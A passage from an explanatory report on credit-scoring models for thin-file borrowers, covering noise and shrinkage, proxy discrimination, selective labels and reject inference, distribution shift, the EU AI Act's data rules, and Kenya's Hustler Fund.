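If true scores in the group have a standard deviation of 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, w is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8. Raising the standard deviation of the noise to about 9.2 lowers w to 0.3. Ten independent signals, each as noisy as the short record, would together raise w back to about 0.81, but features from the same phone are rarely independent, so ten of them will usually raise it much less.

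Shrinkage makes the lender's estimates more accurate on average. Without it, the lender would approve many people with short records who had merely been lucky. Shrinkage also helps some weak applicants. With a cut-off of 75 and a signal of 65, the lender refuses the applicant with the long record, whose estimate is 68, and approves the one with the short record, whose estimate is 75.5. Good borrowers lose out when their group's average is below the cut-off, as it usually is for thin-file borrowers. A logistic regression has no explicit w, but fitting it gives noisy features smaller weights, which has a similar effect.

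### How much noise matters in American mortgages

The most detailed estimate of the harm this does comes from the United States. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined credit-bureau records for 50 million people with data on property, income and mortgage lenders. They studied an ordinary credit score, VantageScore 3.0, rather than a digital footprint. To learn about refused applicants, they checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years of applying.

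The score's AUC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. To test whether the model or the data caused the gap, Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave minority and low-income applicants more weight in training, but neither step narrowed it much. Differences in the credit files accounted for about half of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for files with one or two accounts and 0.85 for files with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have the shortest files.

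To estimate the effect on lending, they built a model of a mortgage lender that uses a more general version of the shrinkage formula. The noise in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. If the score had been equally precise for both groups, the minority approval rate would have risen by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would have come from fewer refusals of people whom the lender would have approved had it known their true risk.

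Better information would have raised the approval rate of low-income applicants much less, by only 0.8 points. A more precise score helps lenders find good borrowers, but it also helps them spot bad risks they had been approving by mistake. The low-income estimate is also statistically weaker, and all the lending results depend on assumptions about how risk and noise are distributed. Still, the estimated effect for minorities is large, with better information closing half of the approval gap. The other half comes from causes that a better score wouldn't change, including real differences in default risk.

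Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and these groups' standing improved as a result. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a better model can improve predictions for people with poor data and still be less accurate for them than for people with good data.

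### How a footprint can stand in for income, sex or ethnicity

Removing sex or ethnicity from a model doesn't remove information about it, because other inputs can act as proxies. An expensive phone suggests a high income, but the type of device is also a clue to sex. Women's World Banking's *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender* notes that women are less likely than men to own a phone, and less likely to own a smartphone. Location can indicate ethnicity where groups live apart, and contacts can indicate it where people mostly know others from their own group. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that a patent belonging to Lenddo, a credit-scoring company, lists both applicants' friends and the places they visit. Kenyan lenders may not need proxies for age or sex, since their identity checks already provide both.

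A model can misjudge a group without knowing who belongs to it. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female borrowers and will accept a default rate of up to 15%.

| Phone | Men | Men's default rate | Women | Women's default rate | Combined default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 600 | 10% | 300 | 10% | 10% |
| Basic phone | 400 | 30% | 700 | 12% | 18.5% |

A model that uses only the type of phone will reject everyone with a basic one. That excludes 70% of the women, although the excluded women's default rate is well within the lender's limit. The type of phone predicts default, so the lender can defend using it, but a model that also used the applicant's sex would approve these women.

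American law forbids lenders to use race or sex directly and restricts neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that the footprint variables Berg and colleagues studied are probably correlated with race. It says a lender may still be allowed to use such variables if it can show a business need and has no less discriminatory alternative.

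Researchers rarely get the data to measure what happens in practice. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had such data for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, which examines 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 on a US platform that makes decisions automatically using both traditional and non-traditional data. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, so a higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for their level of risk.

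Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3–8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform wouldn't share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. This suggests that the platform charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

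Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors but barely changed the AUC, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that looked only at the AUC would have seen almost no reason to add them. The corrected model would have raised approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants, but US law doesn't allow lenders to use it. The audit is limited because it relies on the platform's own estimates of race and sex, based on names and addresses, and because comparing returns can reveal unfair prices but not unfair refusals.

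Kenyan evidence on sex is much more limited. The lender Tala reports that 26% of its borrowers were taking their first digital loan and that most of these were women (Wanjiku, 2025, *More women embrace digital loans amid rising mobile access*). This suggests that phone-based lending reaches women, but without figures for refused applicants it can't show whether women and men of equal risk are equally likely to get a loan.

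### Good borrowers whom the bureau misses

The shrinkage formula also shows why footprints can help. The refused applicant in the earlier example had a signal of 95 and needed a w of at least two-thirds to pass. A nearly empty credit bureau file can't produce a w that high, but months of mobile-money records might.

Some direct evidence for this comes from Mexico. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* used data from a large online lender and found that purchases through a delivery app predicted creditworthiness for people with no credit history. A USAID (2024) summary of what appears to be the same project describes records of groceries, medicines and cash deliveries. The researchers also built models that let different features matter for men and women. Where the law permits such models, they would address the problem in the basic-phone example.

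Blattner and Nelson's study of American mortgages supports this. When they left the lender in their model with only applicants' credit scores, the gap in wrongful refusals between disadvantaged applicants and others widened. The information they removed, such as the size of an applicant's other debts and the value of the home, is more closely related to repayment than a phone's battery or browser. But adding records of payday loans, which ordinary bureaus often miss, did not narrow the difference in accuracy between groups.

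In Kenya, the claims are mostly about coverage. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, a draft report for the World Bank and its private-sector arm, the IFC, estimated that bureau data cover only 40% of small businesses and that alternative data could raise coverage to 75%. That would be a large improvement, but the new records may not be very informative. A business that goes from no record to a few weeks of parsed messages may still be in the same position as the applicant with a w of 0.3.

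## Testing the model on people who have never had a loan

Software can turn the vegetable seller's text messages into features within minutes, but the lender must lend money and wait to learn whether those features predict repayment. A new lender has no past loans to learn from, a problem engineers call the cold start. An established lender knows whether its own borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have.

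### Starting with no outcomes

Banks in Nairobi often begin with an expert scorecard, and start-ups use versions of it. In an invented example, a credit officer gives 30 points for steady income and 20 for a phone number held for more than two years, subtracts 15 for betting, and approves anyone with at least 40. A seller with a steady income and an old phone number scores 50 and gets a loan. If the same seller also bets, the score falls to 35 and the lender refuses. Officers choose such numbers without repayment data, relying on years of experience mostly with people whom banks were willing to serve.

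Some lenders use information from other sources instead. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, several banks and new digital lenders rely heavily on credit bureau scores for new customers, but these scores are little help with thin-file borrowers. They also cite an earlier project that launched a phone-based loan in one East African country using data from another, where digital lending was better established. This lets the model learn from real outcomes, but from different people than those it will score.

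The first model built by Moonshot, the Nairobi scoring firm, relied mainly on the total money moving through an applicant's accounts over six months. One of its data scientists recalled that it may also have used how much the outgoing amounts varied. The team assumed that someone who handled 1.5 million shillings (about $12,000) would certainly repay a loan of 500, but only about 20% of borrowers repaid. The data scientist said this was because people with a lot of cash moving through their accounts don't mind small penalties, often owe money to five or six lenders, and pay when they feel like it.

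The 20% figure is a rough recollection with no repayment deadline, and the explanation came after the event. With a 10% fee, a lender making 100 such loans would have lent 50,000 shillings and got back 11,000, a loss of only about $300. Moonshot discovered the mistake because a lender was willing to lend to the people Moonshot's model favoured. The experiment could not show how well people with low cash flow would have repaid, since a model like this turns them away.

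### Why past borrowers are a poor test sample

The lender observes repayment only for applicants who were given a loan. This is called the selective labels problem, and it arises wherever a decision determines who produces data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring and financial auditing. It also includes the South American study of phone credit, even though the company in that study was unusually permissive.

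Lenders usually test a model on past borrowers held out of its training data. This shows whether the model has merely memorised that data, but it can't show how the model would perform on refused applicants, because everyone in the test group passed the same screening.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 250, and 225 of those (90%) repay. The repayment rate among the 750 refused applicants could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the rate for all applicants could be anything from 22.5% to 97.5%. With a million applicants and the same approval rule, the range would be just as wide. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that a model's largest errors can similarly remain uncertain even with unlimited data from the same approval process.

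Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how much refused applicants differ from approved ones, which Mansouri expresses as a limit on the odds of repayment. Approved borrowers who repay 90% of the time have odds of 9 to 1. If the odds for refused applicants with the same features differ by at most a factor of two, they lie between 4.5 to 1 and 18 to 1, so between 82% and 95% would repay. A lender that needs 85% to repay to break even still wouldn't know whether to lend to them. The lender also has to get the factor of two from outside its own records, either from knowledge of the market or from additional outcomes.

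Few lenders collect those outcomes, but Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, did. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analyses 59,593 applications to the firm from 2013 to 2019. Each had 2,409 features, including nearly 300 on the applicant's device and behaviour on the website. Monedo approved 1,967 of these applicants at random. Among borrowers approved in the normal way, 39% defaulted, meaning they fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

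These figures also give a rough idea of how many good borrowers Monedo was refusing. The firm historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If the random group represents all applicants, between 16% and 27% of those refused would have repaid. The rest would have defaulted, so the firm was right to be cautious.

Kozodoi and colleagues then compared ordinary tests on past borrowers with the model's performance on the random group. The tests typically missed the true AUC by about 0.12, nearly as much as the gap between a decent application score and a good behavioural one. In a simulation, tests on past borrowers predicted a default rate of 1.4% among newly approved applicants, but the true rate was 21%. Much of this gap probably arises because the safest third of past borrowers is much more select than the safest third of all applicants.

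Fairness checks can fail even more completely. A regulator might want to know whether women who would repay are as likely to get a loan as men who would. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a check using only approved applicants will always find perfect equality. Everyone in the data got a loan, so the approval rate is 100% for both groups.

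Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions makes a check possible but adds a new source of error. If a lender refuses 70% of women and its predictions understate the refused women's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, its estimate of the share of all female applicants who would repay is 7 points too low. If its predictions for men are accurate, the lender could find a false gap between the sexes or miss a real one.

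### Which mistakes the lender finds out about

Selective labels also make some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose a lender tries out a new group of customers, such as market traders with basic phones. It needs 85% of them to repay, and in truth 90% would. The lender makes 20 trial loans and will stop lending to the group if fewer than 85% repay, which means 16 or fewer. If each borrower's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of this is

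P(16 or fewer repay) = Σ (k = 0 to 16) C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k) ≈ 0.13

The lender therefore has a 13% chance of cutting off a profitable group through bad luck. If it does, it makes no more loans to these traders, so no new data can correct the mistake. With 200 trial loans, the chance of a repayment rate below 85% would be just under 1%.

A group that looks safer than it is has a different fate. Suppose only 80% would repay.

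| True repayment rate | Right decision | Chance of the wrong one after 20 loans | After 200 loans | What follows a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | keep lending | 13% | just under 1% | lending stops, and so does the evidence |
| 80% | stop | 41% | about 4% | lending continues until the losses show |

The lender is more likely to misjudge the bad group at first, but it keeps lending to that group and soon sees the losses. If it breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay, its fee is about 17.6%. On a loan of 1,000 shillings, it then loses 59 shillings on average if 80% of borrowers repay and gains 59 if 90% do. Lending to the first group and refusing the second therefore cost it the same amount per loan, but its accounts show only the loss from lending.

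These errors add up when a lender tries many small groups. If it gives ten groups 20 loans each, and the true repayment rate in every group is 90%, there is about a 76% chance that it wrongly closes at least one group. Loan outcomes are also rarely independent, since a drought or a badly timed advertising campaign can affect a whole group at once. Twenty loans made in the same week therefore give the lender less information than the 20 independent loans assumed in the calculation.

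A lender can use this asymmetry by being slower to stop lending to a group. If it stops only when 14 or fewer of the first 20 borrowers repay, the chance of wrongly cutting off the good group falls to about 1%. The chance of continuing to lend to the bad group rises to 80%, but further loans will correct that mistake. However, the lender loses money for longer, and more borrowers default.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

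The cheapest way to deal with selective labels is to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders call this reject inference, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it as popular in credit. The simplest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. In another version, lenders train a model on past borrowers, use it to score the refused applicants, and label those below a cut-off as defaulters and the rest as repayers.

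A more careful version, known as parcelling, divides applicants into score bands. If 20% of past borrowers in a band defaulted, the lender might assume that refused applicants in the same band are riskier and that 30% of them would have defaulted. For every 100 refused applicants in the band, it marks 30 as defaulters and adds all 100 to the training data. The extra ten percentage points are the lender's judgement, so the result depends on how accurate that guess is.

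Reweighting doesn't invent any outcomes. It gives more influence to past borrowers who resemble the people missing from the data:

weight = share of this type among all applicants / share of this type among past borrowers

Suppose people with basic phones make up 60% of applicants but only 20% of past borrowers. Each borrower with a basic phone gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, and each smartphone user gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. If 25% of the borrowers with basic phones defaulted and 10% of those with smartphones did, the unweighted default rate is 13% and the weighted rate is 19%. The weighted rate is a better estimate for all applicants if the approved people with basic phones are like the refused ones.

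Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when, among applicants with the same features, approval is unrelated to who would repay. This is plausible when software makes every decision from recorded features. It fails if a loan officer turns people down for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment over an old debt. And if the lender has never approved anyone with a basic phone, it has no repayment records from that group to reweight.

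Heckman models are meant for cases where approval depended on reasons missing from the data. They estimate the approval decision and repayment together, and use the connection between the two to correct the predictions. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, the models worked best when people overrode more than about a fifth of the software's decisions. They did poorly when the software decided alone, as it does at most digital lenders.

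### Bias-aware self-learning

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, adds estimated outcomes for only a few refused applicants. It develops an approach from Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, and works in rounds:

1. Before the first round, the software measures how much each refused applicant resembles past borrowers. It drops those who are very different, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, because they add little.
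2. It takes a random sample of the rest and scores them with a logistic regression trained on past borrowers.
3. It labels only the applicants with the highest and lowest scores, and adds more defaulters than repayers, since refused applicants are riskier on average.
4. It trains a more powerful model on the enlarged data and tests it. If the model has improved, it starts another round from step 2.

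The random group at Monedo included people the firm would normally have refused, so the methods could be compared on them. The last column of the table shows the default rate among the applicants each model would have approved, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Count all refused applicants as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
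| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label them by a cut-off on the model's score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the corrections barely changed the result, and several made it worse. Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter was the most harmful, because it trains the new model to repeat the old one's refusals. Bias-aware self-learning prevented about 18 defaults per 1,000 approved loans compared with ignoring refused applicants, but in the simulations, where the true outcomes were known, it recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selective labels. Three of the five authors worked at Monedo during the research, and the real-world test covers only that firm.

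The method did best in simulations when it labelled only about 3–9% of refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data look like the full population, but errors in the labels often made the model worse. This is a problem for thin-file borrowers because the method's first step excludes the applicants least like past borrowers, whom the lender most needs to learn about.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success improving the test than improving the model. Their Bayesian evaluation keeps refused applicants in the test data and uses an earlier score to estimate each one's chance of default. If that chance is 70%, a random draw marks the applicant as a defaulter 70% of the time. The software calculates the AUC, or any other measure, for borrowers and refused applicants together, then repeats the draws until the average settles. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in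 the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01 and the error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

The procedure is somewhat circular, since it relies on a score from the lender's past decisions to judge people whom those decisions excluded. In the simulations, it still worked better than ignoring refused applicants, even when the scores were quite poor. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better testing would help a lender choose its approval rate and earn up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent, compared with about 2 cents from better training. They also report a gain of $29.27 on a $375 loan, but that is almost 8 cents per dollar, which doesn't match the 5.67-cent estimate. A lender with no useful earlier score, such as Moonshot at the start, couldn't use the method with any confidence.

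### Lending to people the model would refuse

Every method so far depends on an assumption about people the lender has never observed. A lender can replace that assumption with evidence by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. This is a form of exploration, which means making decisions partly to learn from the results.

The lender scores everyone as usual, then gives each applicant the model would refuse a small random chance of approval, such as 5%, and records that chance. Staff must not pick the most promising cases, because that would reintroduce selection bias. When the loans fall due, each borrower approved at 5% represents 20 refused applicants. The lender can then use the repayment results to estimate the model's errors, retrain it, or find that it should be lending to a group it had refused.

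The cost depends on how risky refused applicants are. Kozodoi and colleagues assume a $375 loan with 17.33% interest in their profit calculation. This example also assumes that the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe. On those terms, a lender would lose about $80 per loan to a group with a 66% default rate, or about $158,000 on 1,967 random loans. These are not Monedo's terms or losses, but they show why a small firm might hesitate. In the Nairobi example, the lender would lose far less, about 12,000 shillings (roughly $95) before staff and other costs, on 200 loans of 1,000 shillings to a group that repays at 80%.

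The experiment can also harm borrowers. About 1,300 people in Monedo's random group fell at least three months behind. Someone who defaults on a test loan can face the same penalties as any other defaulter, even though the lender made the loan knowing that its own model might rate the borrower as too risky. The lender may also raise fees to cover the losses, and customers who repay would then pay more. About 670 people in the random group did repay, and many of them would not otherwise have got a loan. But the better information mainly benefits the lender and later applicants.

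A lender could protect test borrowers by keeping the loans very small and quietly cancelling fees and bureau reports once it has recorded whether they repaid. The lender would then bear most of the harm from a default, and the borrowers' reasons to repay would not change. Promising no penalties in advance could distort the results by making borrowers less likely to repay, as the Hustler Fund's low repayment suggests.

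Choosing the test cases carefully can also reduce the number of loans needed. Mansouri ranks people whose outcomes are unknown by how much learning each outcome would reduce uncertainty about the model's worst errors, relative to the cost of learning it. To test this, Mansouri hid known repayment outcomes and then revealed some of them. Revealing about 16% in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. A real lender can't look up the result of a loan it never made, so it would still have to lend the money and wait. It would also have to set a limit in advance on how different refused applicants might be, which a random sample doesn't require.

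### Why a high Gini can go with many defaults

Even a test on the right people can mislead a lender that relies on the wrong metric. The Kenyan product lead who complained of default rates of 15–30% had scorecards with Ginis of 0.80–0.85. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that the true Gini was probably 0.25 at most, but no general rule converts a default rate into a Gini, because the Gini measures how well scores separate repayers from defaulters, regardless of how many there are of each.

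Suppose a credit score has only two bands, with 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in the upper band, and the lender approves everyone in that band. If ties count as half, the AUC is 0.90 and the Gini is 0.80.

| Would default, of 1,000 applicants | Approved | Defaulters among them | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 660 | 30 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 10.0% |
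| 660 | 372 | 66 | 17.7% |

The score ranks applicants equally well in every row. Only the base rate, the share of all applicants who would default, changes. The cut-off matters just as much to the default rate on approved loans. In the second row, if the lender also approved half of the lower band at random, it would make 830 loans, of which 165 (19.9%) would default. The bankers' figures could therefore be correct even if the scorecards rank people well, because the market could be very risky.

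The Gini may also have been wrong, since 0.80–0.85 is suspiciously high by Nairobi standards. The developers may have measured it on the same loans they used to build the scorecard, or on established borrowers rather than new ones. It is unclear from the product lead's account which explanation is right.

Lenders also need a model to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model predicts that 90% of a group will repay and only 80% do, a lender that needs 85% to repay to break even will approve the group and lose money, however well the model ranks people. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found a similar problem at the US platform LendingClub, where a model's ranking stayed stable while the default rate rose from 15.6% for loans made in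 2013 to 23.3% for those made in 2016.

A lender's overall default rate can hide a weak application score. The same product lead said that 20–30% of new mass-market borrowers in Kenya default, and that lenders rely on good customers, who come back for more loans, to cover the losses. If a fifth of loans go to new borrowers with a 25% default rate and the rest to returning borrowers with a 5% rate, the overall rate is only 9%. To judge the application score, the lender has to compare predicted with actual repayment in each score band, using first loans only.

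### What the EU will require

European law will soon require lenders to deal with some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk in its Annex III. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for its purpose. Its statistical properties must suit the people on whom the lender intends to use the system, and the data must take account of the setting, including its geography and how people there behave. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, and work out how to address them.

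A credit model is meant for everyone who applies, so a lender that has data only on past borrowers may struggle to show that this data is representative. The article allows developers to meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so a lender could add a small sample of loans made at random to its ordinary records. The article doesn't require random loans or any particular correction.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The starting date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date.

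## Checking the model when borrowers, conditions or rules change

A lender tests its model on loans that have already fallen due, then uses it on people who apply later. If those people or their circumstances differ from the training data, a model that passed its tests can start approving the wrong applicants. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. Some of it comes from the lender's own decisions and from borrowers who learn what raises their scores, but much of it comes from new customers, economic shocks and changes in the law.

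### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for what the lender knows about an applicant and y for whether that applicant repays.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in who applies. The mix of x changes, but people with the same x repay as often as before. A lender that advertises on rural radio might attract more people with basic phones, who are neither better nor worse risks than earlier basic-phone users.
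- **Prior-probability shift** is a change in the overall default rate, while repayers as a group and defaulters as a group look the same as before. A drought that doubles everyone's odds of default would have this effect.
- **Concept shift** is a change in what a given behaviour implies about repayment. Frequent incoming transfers may indicate good sales until several lending apps reach a town, after which they may indicate debt.

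A lender can see covariate shift as soon as applications arrive. The other two kinds of shift show up only in repayment, although the inputs sometimes give a hint. Suppose a model flags 60% of future defaulters and 20% of future repayers as risky. If 10% of applicants would default, it flags 24% of all applicants. If it starts flagging 30%, the share who would default may have risen to 25%, since 0.6 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 30%. But the lender may instead have attracted more people with basic phones, and it can't tell which happened until loans fall due. That takes a week or two for a typical phone loan and years for a large instalment loan.

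### The Hustler Fund

Kenya's Hustler Fund changed the borrowers, the scoring and the penalties at once. The government launched it on 30 November 2022 with loans starting at 500 shillings, due after 14 days, at 8% interest a year. By 19 December, 16.6 million customers had signed up and the Fund had lent 9.6 billion shillings. It could hardly have made a profit, because a 500-shilling loan earns only about 1.5 shillings in 14 days and so needs a 99.7% chance of being repaid to break even, before running costs.

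The best-known figure for the Fund's performance is a default rate of 68.3%, from the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), which urged the government to scrap the Fund. The report's summary pairs this figure with December 2023, but the main text dates it to December 2022, weeks after the launch. The first loans fell due on 14 December, and any loan made after the 17th wasn't due until the new year. If 68.3% is the share of all lending not yet repaid, it includes loans that weren't yet due. Mwesigwa and colleagues also report a rate above 68%, but their source is the Commission.

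The government made a similar objection. The minister responsible, Wycliffe Oparanya, called it misleading to draw conclusions from one month's data and complained that the Commission had not consulted the ministry (Muganda, 2025, *Ministry slams KHRC over Hustler Fund report, terms it politically biased*). Official totals do show a rising share of money repaid. The table combines figures from *Kenyans to Get More Loans With Launch of Hustler Group Loan* (Office of the President of Kenya, 2023), *Hustler Fund reports 78% repayment rate amid management scrutiny* (Murimi, 2024), and the Fund's accounts in *Report of the Auditor-General on Financial Inclusion Fund (Hustler Fund)* (Office of the Auditor-General, 2026).

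| Date | Lent since launch (billion shillings) | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 30.0 | 19.7 | 66% |
| July 2024 | 54.5 | 42.5 | 78% |
| June 2025 | 72.3 | 58.6 | 81% |

In the year to June 2025 alone, repayments came to about 90% of new lending. The rate can be this high even if most of the early borrowers never repaid. Suppose ten people borrow 500 shillings each and six never repay. If the other four repay and then each take and repay ten more loans, the group will have repaid 44 of its 50 loans, or 88%, although most of them defaulted.

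Something like this seems to have happened. Eastleigh Voice's *No evidence to support Sh6 billion Hustler Fund write-off* reports that Susan Mang'eni, the senior official for small businesses, told MPs that about 10 million people borrowed roughly 500 shillings each in the first month and never repaid. That equals about 60% of the customers who had signed up by 19 December. The official defence is therefore right about the Fund as a whole, but the first-month losses in the official account are nearly as bad as those in the Commission's.

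The audits give a rough loss rate for a longer period. The Fund had lent 32 billion shillings by June 2023. A year later, 8.7 billion had been outstanding for more than a year, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Hustler, Uwezo, and other funds struggle with billions in unpaid loans*. That is about 27% of the money lent in the first seven months. The auditors also flagged 1.6 billion shillings of duplicate loans, so weak identity checks may account for some of the loss.

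Citizen Digital's *Oparanya defends Hustler Fund against 'politically-motivated' KHRC report* reports that Oparanya also argued that the government had put in only 14 billion shillings and that the Fund had lent this money repeatedly. But the gap between lending and repayment in June 2025 was 13.7 billion, almost as much as the government had contributed. Some of the unpaid loans weren't yet due, and private lenders had supplied part of the money.

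By July 2026, the Fund had lent 90 billion shillings to 28 million borrowers, of whom about 10 million had borrowed again, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

### Features, enforcement and politics

The Fund's designers left betting and account turnover out of the score to reach more people. The telecoms manager who described this to Mwesigwa and colleagues recalled that some people had qualified for only 100 shillings under existing scores. But leaving out these features probably mattered less than accepting almost everyone. An applicant needed little more than an identity card, a mobile-money account and a SIM card in use for over 30 days. Among Monedo's borrowers in Spain, the default rate was 66% for those approved at random and 39% for those the firm had screened. The loans and the country were different, but the comparison shows that a lack of screening can produce a gap of this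 size without any political cause.

Enforcement was weak from the start. Two weeks before the launch, the Treasury announced that it would not report defaulters to credit bureaus (Muiruri, 2022, *No collateral required for 'Hustler' loans, defaulters won't be listed on CRB*). The interest rate rose to 9.5% after the due date, which added about 0.6 shillings a month to a 500-shilling debt. After 30 days the Fund froze the borrower's account, but the Kenya Human Rights Commission points out that borrowers could switch to another phone company.

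Oparanya later threatened defaulters but then said they would not be listed with a credit bureau, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *CS Oparanya Clarifies Decision to List Hustler Fund Defaulters on CRB*. Repayment seems to have improved without listing, which suggests that the lack of listing alone doesn't explain the early defaults. But the later borrowers differed from the early ones, since many had already repaid once and could hope for a larger loan.

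The evidence on politics is weaker still. The Commission describes a growing belief that the loans were a reward for electing the president and that nobody needed to repay them. The telecoms manager likewise said the businesses involved treated the Fund as a political promise. Neither source measures how many borrowers thought this way.

The government could separate these causes better with data it probably already holds. It could score the first borrowers with an older model that includes betting and turnover, and check whether most of the defaults came from people that model would have refused. Comparing similar borrowers in counties that voted for and against the president would give some indication of the political effect. To measure the effect of bureau listing, the Fund could tell a random group of new applicants about it before they decide whether to borrow.

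### Moving a model to another country

A lender entering a new country has no repayment records there. Speakman, in *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, points out that the lender also doesn't yet know who its borrowers will be. Reweighting past loans requires knowing what share of the new borrowers each type of person makes up, but the lender has no borrowers in that country before launch.

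One solution is to combine data on three groups the lender can observe: phone users in the old country, borrowers in the old country, and phone users in the new one. In an invented example, basic-phone users make up 50% of phone users in the old country but only 30% of borrowers, so their share of borrowers is 0.6 times their share of users. For smartphone users, the ratio is 1.4. In the new country, 80% of phone users have basic phones.

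expected share of borrowers with basic phones = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.4) ≈ 63%

If 25% of borrowers with basic phones default and 10% of those with smartphones do, the expected default rate rises from 14.5% in the old country to about 19.5% in the new one. The lender can set more realistic fees and cut-offs before making a loan.

The calculation corrects only for covariate shift. It assumes that each group will be as keen to borrow as before, and that a basic phone implies the same risk in both countries. The lender can check the first assumption within days of launching, but the second only when loans fall due. The second is a concern because Björkegren and Grissen's best standard model did much worse on later customers, even within one South American phone company. A small trial in the new country is therefore safer than a full launch, even if the model worked well at home.

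### Economic shocks

For decades, lenders had relied on rising unemployment as a sign that more borrowers would miss payments, but this relationship broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. Yet the share of credit-card debt in arrears fell, from about 2.7% in early 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021, as the government sent people money and lenders let them postpone payments. A model trained before the pandemic could have greatly overestimated how strongly a lost job predicted default at the time, and one trained during the pandemic could underestimate it once the support ended.

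Upstart, the US lending platform, ran into trouble after that support ended, as inflation rose and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4% in 2022. Many of the loans made through Upstart in 2021 and early 2022 earned investors less than its models had predicted. New lending through the platform fell from about $4.1 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to about $1.5 billion a year later. Higher interest rates also put off borrowers and investors, so the fall doesn't measure the model's error, but it does show how quickly a platform that relies on outside investors can shrink when they stop trusting its predictions.

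### When rules take inputs away

Lenders can also lose access to the data. Google announced in October 2018 that it would restrict which apps in its Play store could read text messages and call logs, and it began removing apps that broke the rule in early 2019. Since 31 May 2023, it has also barred personal-loan apps from reading contacts, photos and precise location. The Reserve Bank of India went further in September 2022, barring lenders' apps from accessing files, contact lists or call logs. The apps may use the camera, microphone or location once to sign up a borrower, with the borrower's consent.

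These rules followed complaints that lenders used borrowers' contacts to shame them into paying, and they protect borrowers. But a model can wrongly refuse people if its developers don't adapt it to the missing data. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.004 to the log-odds of repayment for each contact in the phone, and the vegetable seller has 200 contacts. If the software records the missing list as zero contacts, the log-odds drop by 0.8 and the seller's score falls from 0.78 to 0.61. The app now refuses the seller, even though the seller's behaviour hasn't changed.

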